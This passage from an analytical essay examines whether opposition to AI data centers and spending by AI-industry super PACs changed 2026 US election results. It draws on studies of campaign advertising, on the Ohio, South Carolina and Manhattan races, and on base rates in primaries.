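Searching many places makes a false attribution more likely. If each comparison has a 27% chance of showing a "significant" difference when there is no effect, ten independent comparisons have a 96% chance of producing at least one. Commentators on the 2026 results had hundreds of places to choose from. Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, pointed to New Jersey's 2nd congressional district, where a Democrat won unexpectedly. Data centers may well have helped there, but a landslide produces unexpected wins in many districts, and some of those districts will have had a fight over a data center even if the wins and the fights are unrelated.

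### Randomised candidate profiles

An experiment can avoid these problems by randomly assigning positions to candidates. A computer randomly chooses the party, age, occupation and policies of two invented candidates, and respondents say which one they would vote for. Over thousands of choices, candidates who would regulate AI are no older, richer or more Democratic on average than those who wouldn't. If those who would regulate AI win 53% of their contests and those who wouldn't win 47%, the position caused the 6-point difference within the experiment.

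That figure is an average, so a committed minority can outweigh an indifferent majority, as in the hypothetical electorate of 1,000 voters. If 70% of respondents are 2 points more likely to choose a candidate who would regulate AI, 5% are 60 points less likely, and the rest don't care, the average effect is 1.4 − 3.0, or −1.6 points. This average is useful to a candidate, but it is a misleading measure of what the public prefers.

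The effect also depends on what else is in the profile. Without party labels, respondents have little other information and may give each policy more weight than they would on a real ballot. An experiment about Ohio should show a Democrat against a Republican, and should sometimes give both the same position on data centers, as happened in many real races. It can rule out the possibility that candidates who opposed data centers were simply better candidates but, like other choice experiments, it can't show how many voters in November knew the candidates' positions.

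### Ohio, Texas and Georgia

The case that data centers changed the results in 2026 rests largely on statewide races. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), an Associated Press report, noted that the Democrats who ended long Republican control of the governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all taken hard-line stances against data centers. Gina Hinojosa, who promised to halt approvals of new data centers, beat Greg Abbott in Texas. Amy Acton won in Ohio, on the same ballot as Brown.

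Three winners who shared a position are weak evidence that it helped them win, because so many Democrats held it. Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against the large technology companies, counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democrats or their allies used messages about holding the industry to account (*The AI Election*, 2026). When a position is that common in a party that wins almost everywhere, most of the winners will have held it. To learn about its effect, an analyst also has to look at Democrats who opposed data centers and lost, and at those who barely mentioned them and won. Garofalo's *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results* (2026) lists Iowa and Nevada as governorships that Democrats also captured. It gives prices, the war and the usual midterm pattern as reasons to have expected a Democratic victory, but notes that few people had predicted the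 scale of the victory.

Brown also ran for the Senate in Ohio in 2024, which allows another comparison. Brown lost that race by nearly 4 points and won in 2026 by about 5, an improvement of roughly 9 points. Over the same two years, the national margin in House elections moved about 16 points towards the Democrats. Brown's swing was smaller than the national one, so this comparison shows no sign of a large extra advantage from data centers.

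A smaller swing than the country's is compatible with a data center effect of 2 or 3 points, if other things held Brown back. He had done better in 2024 than most Democrats could have in Ohio, which left less room to improve, and in 2026 he was no longer the sitting senator and faced a different opponent. But people who credit data centers with his victory need to explain the smaller swing.

The best evidence in their favor comes from Republicans. In August, a memo from the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's campaign arm for Senate races, reportedly called data centers "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck". Its writers had access to private polling and no reason to flatter Brown's campaign. Husted also sponsored a bill to stop data centers from raising household electricity bills. The memo and the bill both suggest that Republican strategists thought the issue was losing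 them votes. The memo doesn't show how many, and a party might also prefer to blame a candidate's record on data centers rather than the president's unpopularity.

University of Massachusetts researchers argued in Talking Points Memo that, nationally, the rejection of data centers and the Democratic sweep were related, and that Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry "may have contributed" to their losses. Just over half of the Republicans in the researchers' August survey opposed a local data center, so there were Republican voters Democrats could win over. Republicans made up about a third of the electorate, so that group was about 17% of all voters.

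The effect on the margin depends on how many of those voters switched. If one in ten did, the margin moved by about 3.4 points, and if one in a hundred did, it moved by about a third of a point. The survey can't distinguish between these cases because it recorded opinions before the election. A survey that interviewed the same people in, say, 2024 and 2026 could show whether Republicans who opposed data centers left the party more often than other Republicans. Even a clear difference might not mean that data centers made them leave, since people who are drifting away from a party often start to disagree with it on many issues at once.

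An effect of 3.4 points is much smaller than the Democrats' national lead of nearly 14 points. The issue could therefore have added to the landslide without causing it, which is consistent with the researchers' cautious wording.

### The Democrats who advertised on data centers

Reason, citing an analysis posted on X, reported that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. Taken at face value, that would mean the message lost votes.

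However, campaigns spend most on advertisements where the race is close, and Tech Oversight found the technology messages in some of the most competitive races. Suppose the advertisements add 1 point wherever they run. In close districts, they raise the Democratic vote from 50% to 51%. In safe districts, Democrats run no such advertisements and win 65%. A simple comparison would then show Democrats who ran the advertisements doing 14 points worse than those who didn't, even though the advertisements gained them 1 point.

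Comparing each Democrat's result with the party's previous result in the same district would reduce much of this problem. It would not help if campaigns started talking about data centers because they were already struggling, or dropped the subject once they felt sure of winning.

Reason offered a different explanation, that candidates of both parties had turned against data centers and Democrats could no longer stand out by opposing them. NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) supports this. By early September, NPR had found more than $45 million of advertising that mentioned data centers, some of it from Republicans who were also attacking data centers.

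The message may also have been a poor one. Operatives from both parties told the *New York Post* shortly before the election that it was not working well with voters. Tech Oversight concluded the opposite, arguing that more than 130 campaigns would not have paid for these advertisements without testing them first. Both could be right if the message persuaded some people but was less effective than one about grocery prices would have been. In that case, Democrats would have won more votes by spending the same money on advertisements about grocery prices, even though voters agreed with them about data centers.

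## What spending on a single issue does to votes and to politicians

A candidate's win or loss doesn't by itself prove whether a single-issue group's spending worked, although the group can cite a win as proof and its critics can cite an expensive loss. Judging the effect requires an estimate of how the candidate would have done without the money. Even if the spending did win votes, it may have done so through advertisements about something else.

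### Why money and winning go together

Candidates with more money tend to win, but some attract money because they were going to win anyway. A group that wants allies in Congress has good reason to support candidates who are sure to win. White describes a "back the winners" strategy among crypto groups, which spread fairly small amounts across races their candidates were very likely to win. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the 2026 general election, mostly on safe seats, according to Stan.

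Close races distort the comparison in the other direction, as they did for the Democrats who advertised on data centers. Donors who want to change a result often give to struggling candidates, so spending can look ineffective in the most expensive races.

*The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) shows how large the first distortion can be. It covers presidential elections from 2000 to 2016, county by county. When the analysis adjusted only for the year, a Democratic advantage of 100 advertisements was associated with a Democratic vote share 0.158 percentage points higher. Adjusting for how each county usually votes reduced that to 0.043 points. Also limiting the comparison to neighbouring counties in the same state and year reduced it to 0.018, about a ninth of the first figure. Most of the apparent effect of advertising came from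 differences between the places where the two parties advertised.

### Mail, phone calls and visits

Field experiments avoid the problem by choosing at random whom a campaign contacts. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 40 earlier studies, most of them randomised, with nine of their own. In the nine new experiments, canvassers from a national organisation visited voters at home and talked about the candidates with a random half and about something unrelated with the rest. Later surveys asked both groups how they would vote. A rival campaign didn't know which voters were in which group, so it couldn't cancel out the difference by replying.

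In general elections, campaign contact in the last two months had an average effect of zero. The best estimate from the earlier studies was that it won over one voter in 800, and the highest figure they could support was one in 175. Earlier contact worked, but the effect wore off. In Ohio's 2016 Senate race, canvassing in late August raised support for the Democrat by about 6 points, but the same voters showed no difference close to Election Day. Canvassing later in the campaign had no effect, even immediately afterward.

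Kalla and Broockman think this is because most voters in a general election can rely on the party label and have by then heard all the arguments they are likely to remember. The studies found clear effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters have no party label to choose by. In Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, one round of canvassing raised support for a candidate by about 11 points a week later, nearly three times the average of around 4 points for other primaries. The AI networks spent most of their money in primaries, where it was most likely to change votes.

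Another exception matters more for niche issues. Only two of the earlier studies found a statistically significant effect close to a general election. In one, the candidates knocked on doors themselves. In the other, an abortion-rights group in Oregon surveyed voters to find supporters of abortion rights, then wrote to them that their Republican senator did not share their view. Support for the senator's opponent rose by 3.9 points, with a margin of error of nearly 3 points either way. So a group can use a single issue to move votes in a general election if it finds people who disagree with their usual candidate on that issue and tells them about the disagreement. The method is hard to use on a large scale because most people don't answer the survey.

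These experiments measure the effect of telling voters about a candidate, not the effect of the candidate's positions. Jon Husted might have gained votes had he turned against data centers in Ohio, even if leaflets about them never changed anyone's mind.

### Television

Campaigns can't easily choose at random who sees a television advertisement, and Kalla and Broockman had only a few studies of television advertising. In the United States, researchers can instead use the borders between media markets, which are areas served by the same local stations. Each county belongs to one market, and campaigns buy advertising for whole markets. Residents of two similar rural counties on either side of a border can therefore see very different numbers of advertisements, for reasons that have little to do with either county.

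*Political Advertising and Election Results* (Spenkuch and Toniatti, 2018) uses these borders to study the 2004, 2008 and 2012 presidential elections. When the average person saw about 22 more advertisements for one candidate than for the other, the vote margin shifted by about half a percentage point.

Sides and colleagues studied more than 4,500 races between 2000 and 2018, using both the same approach and a comparison of all counties over time. Each row of the table gives both methods' estimates of the gain in a candidate's share of the vote from an advantage of 100 advertisements in the last two months of the campaign.

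| Office | Gain in vote share, in points |
|---|---|
| President | 0.02–0.03 |
| US Senate | 0.04–0.06 |
| Governor | 0.06–0.09 |
| US House | 0.08–0.09 |
| State attorney general | 0.19–0.26 |
| State treasurer | 0.34–0.35 |

Advertising had a larger effect in races where voters knew less about the candidates. Few voters have a firm opinion of their state treasurer, for example, so a few advertisements can form one. The effects were still modest. In a Senate race, a shift from an extreme Republican advertising advantage to an extreme Democratic one moved about 1 point of the vote, which could decide a very close election but is far too small to explain a landslide.

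The two studies disagree about how advertising works. Spenkuch and Toniatti found that it mostly changed which party's supporters turned out. Sides and colleagues found no consistent effect on turnout and concluded that advertising persuades people. If Spenkuch and Toniatti are right, a group could win an election without changing anyone's opinion of the candidates or of AI.

Sides and colleagues estimated that an extra vote cost about $200 in Senate races and $125 in races for governor, in prices from 2018 or earlier. These figures apply only to money spent beyond what the other side spends. If both sides spend the same amount, neither gains much, however large the total.

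### Tests of individual advertisements

Average effects could hide a few brilliant advertisements among many useless ones. To check, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 people, in 59 experiments between March and November. Some respondents watched a campaign advertisement, and others watched one for car insurance. On average, the campaign advertisements moved voting intentions by 0.7 points, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Effects were about equally small for Democrats, Republicans and independents, and in primaries as well as the general election. (A later note, *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*, lists eight mistakes in the paper, none of which changes its conclusions.)

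Almost everyone already had an opinion of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, so 2016 was a hard test for political advertising. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) also covers less famous candidates. It analyses every experiment that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns ran on one testing platform in 2018 and 2020, covering 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. The average advertisement moved votes by 2.3 points in the 2018 races for Congress and other offices below the presidency, 1.2 points in such races in 2020, and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race.

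Those figures are for people who watched the whole advertisement and answered questions immediately afterwards, and Hewitt and colleagues expect much smaller effects in real campaigns. One experiment with real online advertising supports this expectation. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomly assigned advertisements that appeared more than 1.1 million times and found only a small effect on the Democratic vote in precincts.

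The campaigns' tests also showed that it was common for an advertisement to be 50% more or less effective than the average. Political scientists' theories and consultants' rules of thumb were little help in predicting which advertisements would work best, and features that helped in 2018 stopped helping in 2020. A campaign with enough money can test several advertisements and broadcast only the best. According to simulations by Hewitt and colleagues, it could be worth spending over a tenth of an advertising budget on such tests.

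### Advertisements that leave out the issue

A group that tests its advertisements has no reason to run them on its own issue if another issue wins more votes. Suppose an advertisement about grocery prices gains a candidate 2 points and one about AI rules gains 1. A group backing a candidate who will vote for the AI rules it wants should run the advertisement about grocery prices. If the candidate wins because of the advertising, the group has gained a vote in Congress, but the result only shows that voters care about grocery prices.

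Fairshake, the crypto industry's largest super PAC, followed this approach in 2024, when its advertisements hardly mentioned cryptocurrency. White recalls that after Sherrod Brown lost that year's Senate race in Ohio, Fairshake announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate". Even if Fairshake did cause his defeat, that would not mean Ohioans had voted for looser rules on cryptocurrency, because its campaign hadn't asked them to.

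Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* reported in February 2026 that AI investors were copying Fairshake's methods. The two big AI networks' advertisements mostly left out AI, too.

The omission is some evidence that AI has low salience for voters, which is the simplest explanation that covers both networks. Each probably expected other subjects to win more votes, whatever voters thought of AI. Leading the Future might have avoided AI because light regulation is unpopular, but that would not explain why Public First mostly avoided it too, since Public First favours stricter rules, which most people say they want.

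A group that wanted evidence about its issue could copy the Oregon mail experiment. It could send a random half of its target voters a leaflet about the candidates' positions on AI regulation and the other half nothing. If the first half voted differently, the issue would have changed votes, at least among people who had just read about it.

### Does it matter who paid?

Super PACs must put their names on their advertisements, but voters cannot tell from a name like American Mission that the group is connected to AI. The donors' names are in public filings that few voters read.

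Experiments suggest that disclosing a group's donors can make its attack ads less effective. In *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?*, Dowling and Wichowsky (2013) showed people an outside group's attack on a candidate. Those also given information about the group's donors supported the attacked candidate more than those who were not. In *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors*, Ridout, Franz and Fowler (2015) found that attacks by an unknown group worked better than similar attacks by a candidate, but that revealing the donors removed this advantage.

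The 2016 advertising experiments also compared advertisements from campaigns with those from outside groups. Coppock and colleagues estimated that the groups' advertisements were about 2 points less effective at shifting voting intentions. They couldn't distinguish this difference from zero, but it is about three times the average effect of an advertisement, so they couldn't rule out a difference large enough to matter. The two kinds did about equally well at changing how much people liked the candidates. The experiments didn't test disclosure directly, because viewers received no information beyond what was in the advertisements.

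If a pollster asked whether AI money would make people less likely to vote for a candidate, many of the answers would only express dislike of AI companies, as happens with other "more or less likely" questions. The pollster would learn more by showing everyone the same advertisement, telling a random half who paid for it, and then asking everyone how they would vote. Even then, the result would apply only to voters who find out about the donors, and in a real campaign the opponent usually has to pay to tell them.

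### The Senate race in South Carolina

Annie Andrews, a pediatrician and the Democratic candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, did that. Her opponent was Darline Graham, who was appointed to the seat after her brother, Lindsey Graham, died. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Graham by Stan's count (other counts are lower), more than the AI industry spent on any other competitive general election.

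Andrews's campaign set up a website, *Data Center Darline* (2026), that quoted Graham saying "We have to have data centers" and attributed the money behind her to OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. The site, last updated in late September, put a pro-AI super PAC's spending at just over $1.1 million, so most of the $4.8 million was probably spent in the last five weeks. That would fit the usual pattern of spending rising once a race becomes close.

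Andrews won, Broderick (2026) reported in *Democrat Annie Andrews notches upset win in South Carolina Senate race*. She led 51% to 47% with about 86% of the expected vote counted, according to Raw Story's *Stunning upset in deep red South Carolina* (2026). The Sumter Item's *Democrat Annie Andrews wins US Senate election in South Carolina* (2026) described the result as the end of decades of Republican dominance. WSOC TV's *Data center debate continues following Andrews’ victory in South Carolina* (2026) reported the next day that data centers had divided the candidates and mattered to some voters.

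Graham's loss doesn't show that AI money is useless or that it hurts the candidate it supports. If advertising in this race cost what Sides and colleagues found for earlier Senate races, $4.8 million would have bought about 24,000 votes. Andrews won by about 4 points, which would be about 68,000 votes at the turnout of the state's last two midterms, about 1.7 million each. So the advertisements could have worked as well as political advertising normally does, and Graham would still have lost. Without them, Andrews might have won by 5 to 7 points.

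The assumptions in that calculation favor the super PACs. Advertising costs more than it did in 2018, some of the money may not have gone to television, and Andrews could afford to reply. News From The States reported that Andrews had raised $10.8 million by the end of June. The super PACs' spending also gave Andrews something to attack. If that attack won more votes than the super PACs' advertisements did, the $4.8 million hurt Graham, and the result is compatible with that too.

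Graham also had problems unrelated to AI. Weigel (2026), in *Graham wins South Carolina Senate primary, vindicating Trump*, noted that Graham had never sought office before and won the Republican nomination only narrowly, with Trump's endorsement. Graham also made gaffes late in the campaign, according to NOTUS's *Darline Graham Secures the Nomination for Senate Despite Late Campaign Gaffes*. The Daily Beast's *Nepo Sister Barely Clinches Runoff Despite Trump Backing* (2026) reported that when a reporter asked what legislation Graham would propose to make life more affordable, the senator answered "We'll see when I get there".

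The size of the swing gives a rough limit on the combined effect of all these local causes. *Annie Andrews Beats Darline Graham, Delivering South Carolina Shock* (Silverman and Frank, 2026) reports that Trump won South Carolina by about 18 points in 2024 and Lindsey Graham won by about 10 in 2020. The swing from Trump's result to Andrews's was about 22 points, while the national margin in House elections moved by about 16. The swing from Lindsey Graham's result was about 14 points, compared with about 11 nationally. So South Carolina moved roughly 3 to 6 points more than the country did. That difference is the combined effect of data centers, AI money, an inexperienced candidate and a well-funded opponent, though any one of them could have had a larger effect if others offset it.

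The race shows that $4.8 million in AI money does not guarantee a candidate's victory in a Republican state, but few people would have claimed that it did. To learn more, an analyst would need to compare many races, including ones where similar Republicans had no AI money.

### Getting results without spending

A group that has little effect on voters might still have a large effect on laws if politicians change their positions to keep it from spending against them. Chamon and Kaplan (2013) model this in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*. In earlier models, a group offers a candidate money in return for support. In theirs, the offer also depends on what the opponent does, so the group can threaten to fund the opponent of any candidate who refuses.

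Suppose two candidates, A and B, are in a close race. A candidate who backs the group's position loses 1 point, because some voters dislike it. If only one of them backs it, the group spends enough to give that candidate 3 points. If both back it, or neither does, the group spends nothing. The table shows A's margin in each case.

| | B backs the group | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A backs the group | No change, no spending | A gains 2, group spends on A |
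| A refuses | A loses 2, group spends on B | No change, no spending |

A and B each end up 2 points better off by backing the group, whatever the other does, so both back it. The race is as close as it was before, and the group has two supporters without having spent anything. If both candidates would privately have preferred to refuse, they are in a prisoner's dilemma: each one's best choice leads to a result that both like less than if they had both refused. An earlier version of the paper, *Political Threats and Patterns of Campaign Contributions* (2004), describes close races in these terms.

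Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003) pointed out in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* that government decisions are worth enormous sums to the people they affect. If contributions could buy those decisions, donors should give far more than they do. One possible explanation is that contributions buy very little. In Chamon and Kaplan's model, visible contributions instead understate a group's influence, because much of it comes from money the group never has to spend.

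The threat stops working if the position is too unpopular. If backing the group lost a candidate 5 points instead of 1, the only candidate to back it would gain 3 points from the money but still end up 2 points behind, so both candidates would refuse. A threat should therefore work best on questions that few voters notice, such as whether federal rules override state laws on AI safety reports, and worst on something as visible as a data center.

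It also depends on how many votes the candidates think the money can move. Going by the experiments, a shift of 3 points is large for a general election but realistic for a primary. A legislator in a safe seat may therefore still have good reason to fear a well-funded primary challenger.

### Have AI groups frightened legislators?

Leading the Future had the money to make threats. It held $31.5 million at the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, and still had more than $20 million after the election. Sledge describes the model it took from Fairshake as using a large war chest to punish candidates who support unwelcome regulation and reward those who might be friendly.

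The choice of races also fits the theory. Chamon and Kaplan predict that groups with a narrow interest will give mainly to candidates who win easily, and the AI networks largely avoided competitive general election races. But the groups may instead have wanted to be on good terms with future members of Congress. Campaign finance observers gave Sledge a third explanation, that the groups had noticed how unpopular the industry was and were avoiding races where their support could do harm. Spending on safe seats would be expected under all three explanations, so the pattern doesn't help much in choosing between them.

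There is little sign that politicians were afraid to oppose data centers. *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (Keith, 2026) reported that Francesca Hong, a Democratic candidate for governor of Wisconsin, and Vivek Ramaswamy, a Republican candidate for governor of Ohio, had both called for a moratorium. Both parties also paid for the advertisements against data centers that NPR counted. The model predicts this for a position that loses many votes. It is weaker evidence about AI regulation, the issue Leading the Future was set up to fight over.

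The clearest evidence that such spending does not deter politicians from supporting AI regulation comes from the Manhattan primary, where Leading the Future spent millions against Alex Bores. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. One primary in a liberal district is weak evidence about the rest of the country. Deterrence elsewhere could also go unseen, because a legislator in Ohio or Texas who decided not to sponsor an AI bill would have had no reason to announce it.

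Crypto provides the best evidence that such threats can work. In June 2025, seven months after Fairshake took credit for Brown's defeat, 18 Democratic senators joined most Republicans in passing a bill the industry wanted on cryptocurrencies tied to the dollar. Some may have feared that Fairshake would spend against them, while others may have believed that the industry needed rules, but the vote count doesn't reveal their motives.

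A better test would use the method Bouton and colleagues applied to guns. If legislators fear the AI industry's campaign spending, those who face a primary soon should be less willing to sponsor AI regulation than those retiring or with years left in their terms, and the gap should have widened after Leading the Future announced its campaign fund in August 2025. The comparison should leave out data center bills, because voters are watching those too closely.

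Whether spending deters politicians depends on what they believe it can do, and they can be wrong. Fairshake's claim to have removed Brown was useful as a threat whether or not it was true, as long as other senators believed it. Groups therefore have a reason to exaggerate their victories, and conspicuous defeats weaken their threats. White argues that crypto's leverage in Congress came largely from lawmakers' fear, and that Brown's return has weakened it. Stan reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. If fear had been holding legislators back, some should become bolder in the new Congress after seeing Brown and Andrews win. If they behave as before, either they are still afraid or they were never very afraid.

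## Base rates in primaries and the win rates that groups report

Politicians have more reason to fear a campaign group if its candidates usually win. But the easiest way for a group to get a good record is to back candidates who were going to win anyway. Judging such a record requires a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in comparable elections. For AI policy, the base rates in primaries matter most because the two big AI networks spent most of their money there.

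### Who votes in a primary

In recent midterm years, about a fifth of eligible Americans voted in a primary, while nearly half voted in the general election. New York's 12th District, the Manhattan seat that drew the most AI money, has roughly 775,000 residents, and about 90,000 people voted in its Democratic primary in 2022. Only registered Democrats may vote in that primary, and the candidate with the most votes wins, even with far less than half of them. Texas holds a runoff between the top two candidates if nobody wins a majority.

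In *On the Representativeness of Primary Electorates* (2020), John Sides and several co-authors found that primary voters had much the same backgrounds and policy views as their party's other voters, although commentators often describe them as the party's extreme wing. The study used official turnout records and surveys from 2008 to 2014, and the finding held whether or not the state let people outside the party take part. A Democratic primary is therefore fair evidence about that district's Democrats, but not about Republicans or about Democrats in very different places.

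In the model of one vote, party attachment could outweigh everything else. In a primary, it no longer separates the candidates, and most of the issue terms are small because candidates of the same party agree on most things. Many voters are then nearly balanced between two candidates, so a niche issue can decide their votes. But a familiar name or an endorsement from a politician they trust can also decide them, and both are easier to notice than a candidate's position on AI safety reports.

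### Incumbents, front-runners and newcomers

Sitting members of the House almost never lose a primary. Four lost renomination in 2018, eight in 2020, 14 in 2022 and four in 2024. Somewhat fewer than 400 sought it each time, so about 98% succeeded across the four elections. The 2022 figure was high partly because new district boundaries forced six pairs of members to run against each other. In one of those contests, Jerrold Nadler beat Carolyn Maloney in New York's 12th District.

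Robert Boatright argued in *Getting Primaried* (2013) that primary challenges to incumbents had not become much more common than in earlier decades, but had become more visible because national groups raised money around the ideological ones. When an incumbent loses, there is often an obvious and unusual reason. Thomas Massie, a Republican from Kentucky, lost in May 2026 after President Trump campaigned against him over his role in the push to release the Epstein files, according to The Intercept's *AIPAC, AI, Crypto and Gambling Are Hiding Their Big Election Spends* (2026).

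A Utah primary in June shows why the base rate matters. Karianne Lisonbee, a state legislator, challenged Representative Blake Moore and made his position on a large proposed data center a central issue. Moore didn't oppose the project, and he won, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* reported. An incumbent would very probably have won whether or not Utah Republicans minded data centers, so Moore's victory is weak evidence of what they think.

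Open seats, where no incumbent is running, are harder to predict. In *Primary Elections in the United States* (2019), Shigeo Hirano and James Snyder found that voters in a party's safe seats tend to nominate candidates with relevant experience, such as state legislators, when they run. Rachel Porter and Sarah Treul have argued that this advantage has shrunk in recent years, so newcomers probably have a better chance than they used to. A candidate who leads the polls or has the party's best-known endorsements is still the favourite. Endorsements may have less influence than they appear to, though, because politicians, like donors, prefer to back likely winners.

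### The Democratic primary in Manhattan

Nadler's retirement left the 12th District open in 2026. He endorsed Micah Lasher, a state assembly member who had once worked for him. Governor Kathy Hochul and former mayor Michael Bloomberg also backed Lasher, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Strauss (2026) reports in *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat* that Mayor Zohran Mamdani stayed out of the race.

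Alex Bores, also a member of the state assembly, had sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law, and made regulating AI a key part of his campaign. He was a former computer engineer who had left the data company Palantir over its work on immigration enforcement. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reported that Leading the Future attacked Bores over his legislation, he then complained publicly about the money, and groups partly funded by Anthropic came to his aid only after that.

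On 23 June Lasher won with about 39% of the vote to about 35% for Bores. Jack Schlossberg came a distant third despite being President Kennedy's grandson. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that Lasher had been expected to win.

Lasher had no major AI backer, but he supported AI regulation. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and Axios reported that he supported a moratorium on data center construction. After winning, he promised to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores and said he would not take direction from either of the two big AI companies.

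### Adding up the money

Published totals for the AI money in this race vary a good deal.

| Source | For Bores | Against Bores |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, six days before the vote | More than $10 million, plus a $3.5 million pledge | $7.6 million |
| NOTUS, after the vote | About $13 million | About $8 million |
| Stan, November | About $15 million | More than $8.1 million |
| Rogelberg, June | $19 million | $8 million |

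The figures for spending against Bores agree if we allow for a last week of advertisements. The figures for spending in his favour differ mainly because they cover different groups. Sledge counted $21.3 million from the two main networks. Leading the Future spent $8.1 million of that, which leaves $13.2 million for Public First and matches the NOTUS figure. Rogelberg's $19 million covers every group that favours stricter rules, so the other groups must have spent nearly $6 million.

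Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire and Anthropic investor, had pledged $3.5 million of that. Larsen funds a group called You Can Push Back, and Gage lists another ally of Public First, Dream NYC, which draws on staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street. It is less clear what Stan's $15 million covers, though it may include some of the allied groups' spending. The race is best described as drawing about $21 million from the two main networks, or $27 million from all AI groups.

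Neither total includes the money behind Lasher. NOTUS reported that a super PAC backed by Bloomberg spent $10 million promoting him. (Rogelberg calls this a contribution to Lasher, but the law limits direct contributions to a candidate to a few thousand dollars per donor.) With the $8 million spent against Bores, spending on Lasher's side comes to about $18 million, compared with about $19 million on Bores's side. The $19 million failed to elect Bores, but his supporters didn't greatly outspend his opponents.

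The race was also saturated with advertising. In past Senate races, television advertising cost about $200 per extra vote. At that rate, Leading the Future's $8.1 million would have won about 40,000 votes, close to half the total cast in the district's 2022 primary. No advertising works that well, so most of the money on both sides must have won far fewer votes per dollar than in those Senate races.

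### What the Manhattan result is compatible with

NOTUS reported that observers had seen the race as a likely sign of how Democratic voters felt about AI. The result fits very different accounts of what those voters were doing:

- Leading the Future's advertisements cost Bores the seat.
- The advertisements made no difference, and Lasher won on his endorsements, his record and Bloomberg's money.
- The attacks helped Bores by making him famous, but not by enough.
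- Most voters wanted AI regulated, thought either man would do it, and chose between them on something else.
- Most voters barely thought about AI at all.

Several of these could be true of different voters at once.

The advertisements could have decided the race. Lasher won by about four points, a gap that would have closed if two voters in a hundred had switched from him to Bores, and campaign contact has moved more votes than that in other primaries. But Lasher was already expected to win, so his victory alone is not evidence that the advertisements worked, though they may still have stopped an upset.

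Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, argued the day before the vote that Bores had gained support after coming under attack. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin credited the backlash. Backlash may explain part of the rise, but a state assembly member whom most of the district has never heard of often starts in single digits and rises as undecided voters learn the names. Bores also had $19 million of friendly advertising. Polls taken after the first attacks but before that advertising began would help separate its effect from the backlash, because spending from Anthropic's side couldn't have caused any rise in that period.

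The last two explanations are the hardest to tell apart, because on AI the two candidates differed mainly in emphasis. A voter who cared intensely about AI safety might have preferred Bores as the specialist, while someone with a milder preference for regulation could have been content to vote for Lasher. About 74% of voters chose one of the two men whose names were on the RAISE Act. That doesn't show that 74% wanted the law, because Lasher, according to NOTUS, campaigned on housing, affordability and his long history in Democratic politics.

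Two claims look weaker after this primary. One is that supporting AI regulation keeps a candidate from winning among Manhattan Democrats, since the winner supported it. The other is that being the best-known champion of regulation, with millions in outside help, is enough to win, since the candidate who fit that description lost to a well-connected opponent who broadly agreed.

### A pandemic candidate in Oregon

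Donors had tried something similar in 2022 for an unusual cause, getting Congress to do more to prevent pandemics. Their super PAC, Protect Our Future, was funded mainly by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the crypto exchange FTX. It spent $24 million in that year's Democratic primaries, including more than $10 million to support Carrick Flynn in Oregon's 6th District, which was new and so had no incumbent.

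| | Flynn, 2022 | Bores, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Donors' cause | Pandemic prevention | AI regulation |
| Earlier elected office | None | State assembly |
| Outside money in support | More than $10 million | About $19 million |
| Share of the vote | About 18%, second | About 35%, second |
| Winner | State representative, about 37% | State assembly member, about 39% |

Flynn was a policy researcher who had never run for office. Andrea Salinas, who beat him by two to one, was a sitting state representative. A forecaster who knew only their careers would have predicted that she would win, though perhaps by less. Protect Our Future spent more than $750 for each of Flynn's roughly 13,000 votes. The money also became a campaign issue, especially after a super PAC tied to the House Democratic leadership added about $1 million for Flynn and rival candidates jointly condemned it.

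Salinas hadn't campaigned against pandemic prevention, and most voters probably chose between the candidates on other grounds, so the result doesn't show that Oregon Democrats had rejected it two years after Covid arrived. The same caution applies to AI regulation in Manhattan. Donors spent money in both races because of their cause, but neither race gave voters a choice for or against it.

Bores did 17 points better than Flynn, but he had a seat in the legislature, a law to his name, and months of publicity from his opponents. Two races can't separate those advantages from the effect of the issue, so the difference doesn't measure how much more voters care about AI.

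### Fairshake's 86 wins in 93 races

After the November elections a Fairshake spokesman told an industry newsletter that the network had backed winners in 86 of its 93 races, or about 92%. White split the same record by how competitive each race had been:

| | Won | Races | Share won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairshake's candidate was a clear or likely favourite | 74 | 74 | 100% |
| Competitive | 10 | 18 | 56% |
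| Both together | 84 | 92 | 91% |

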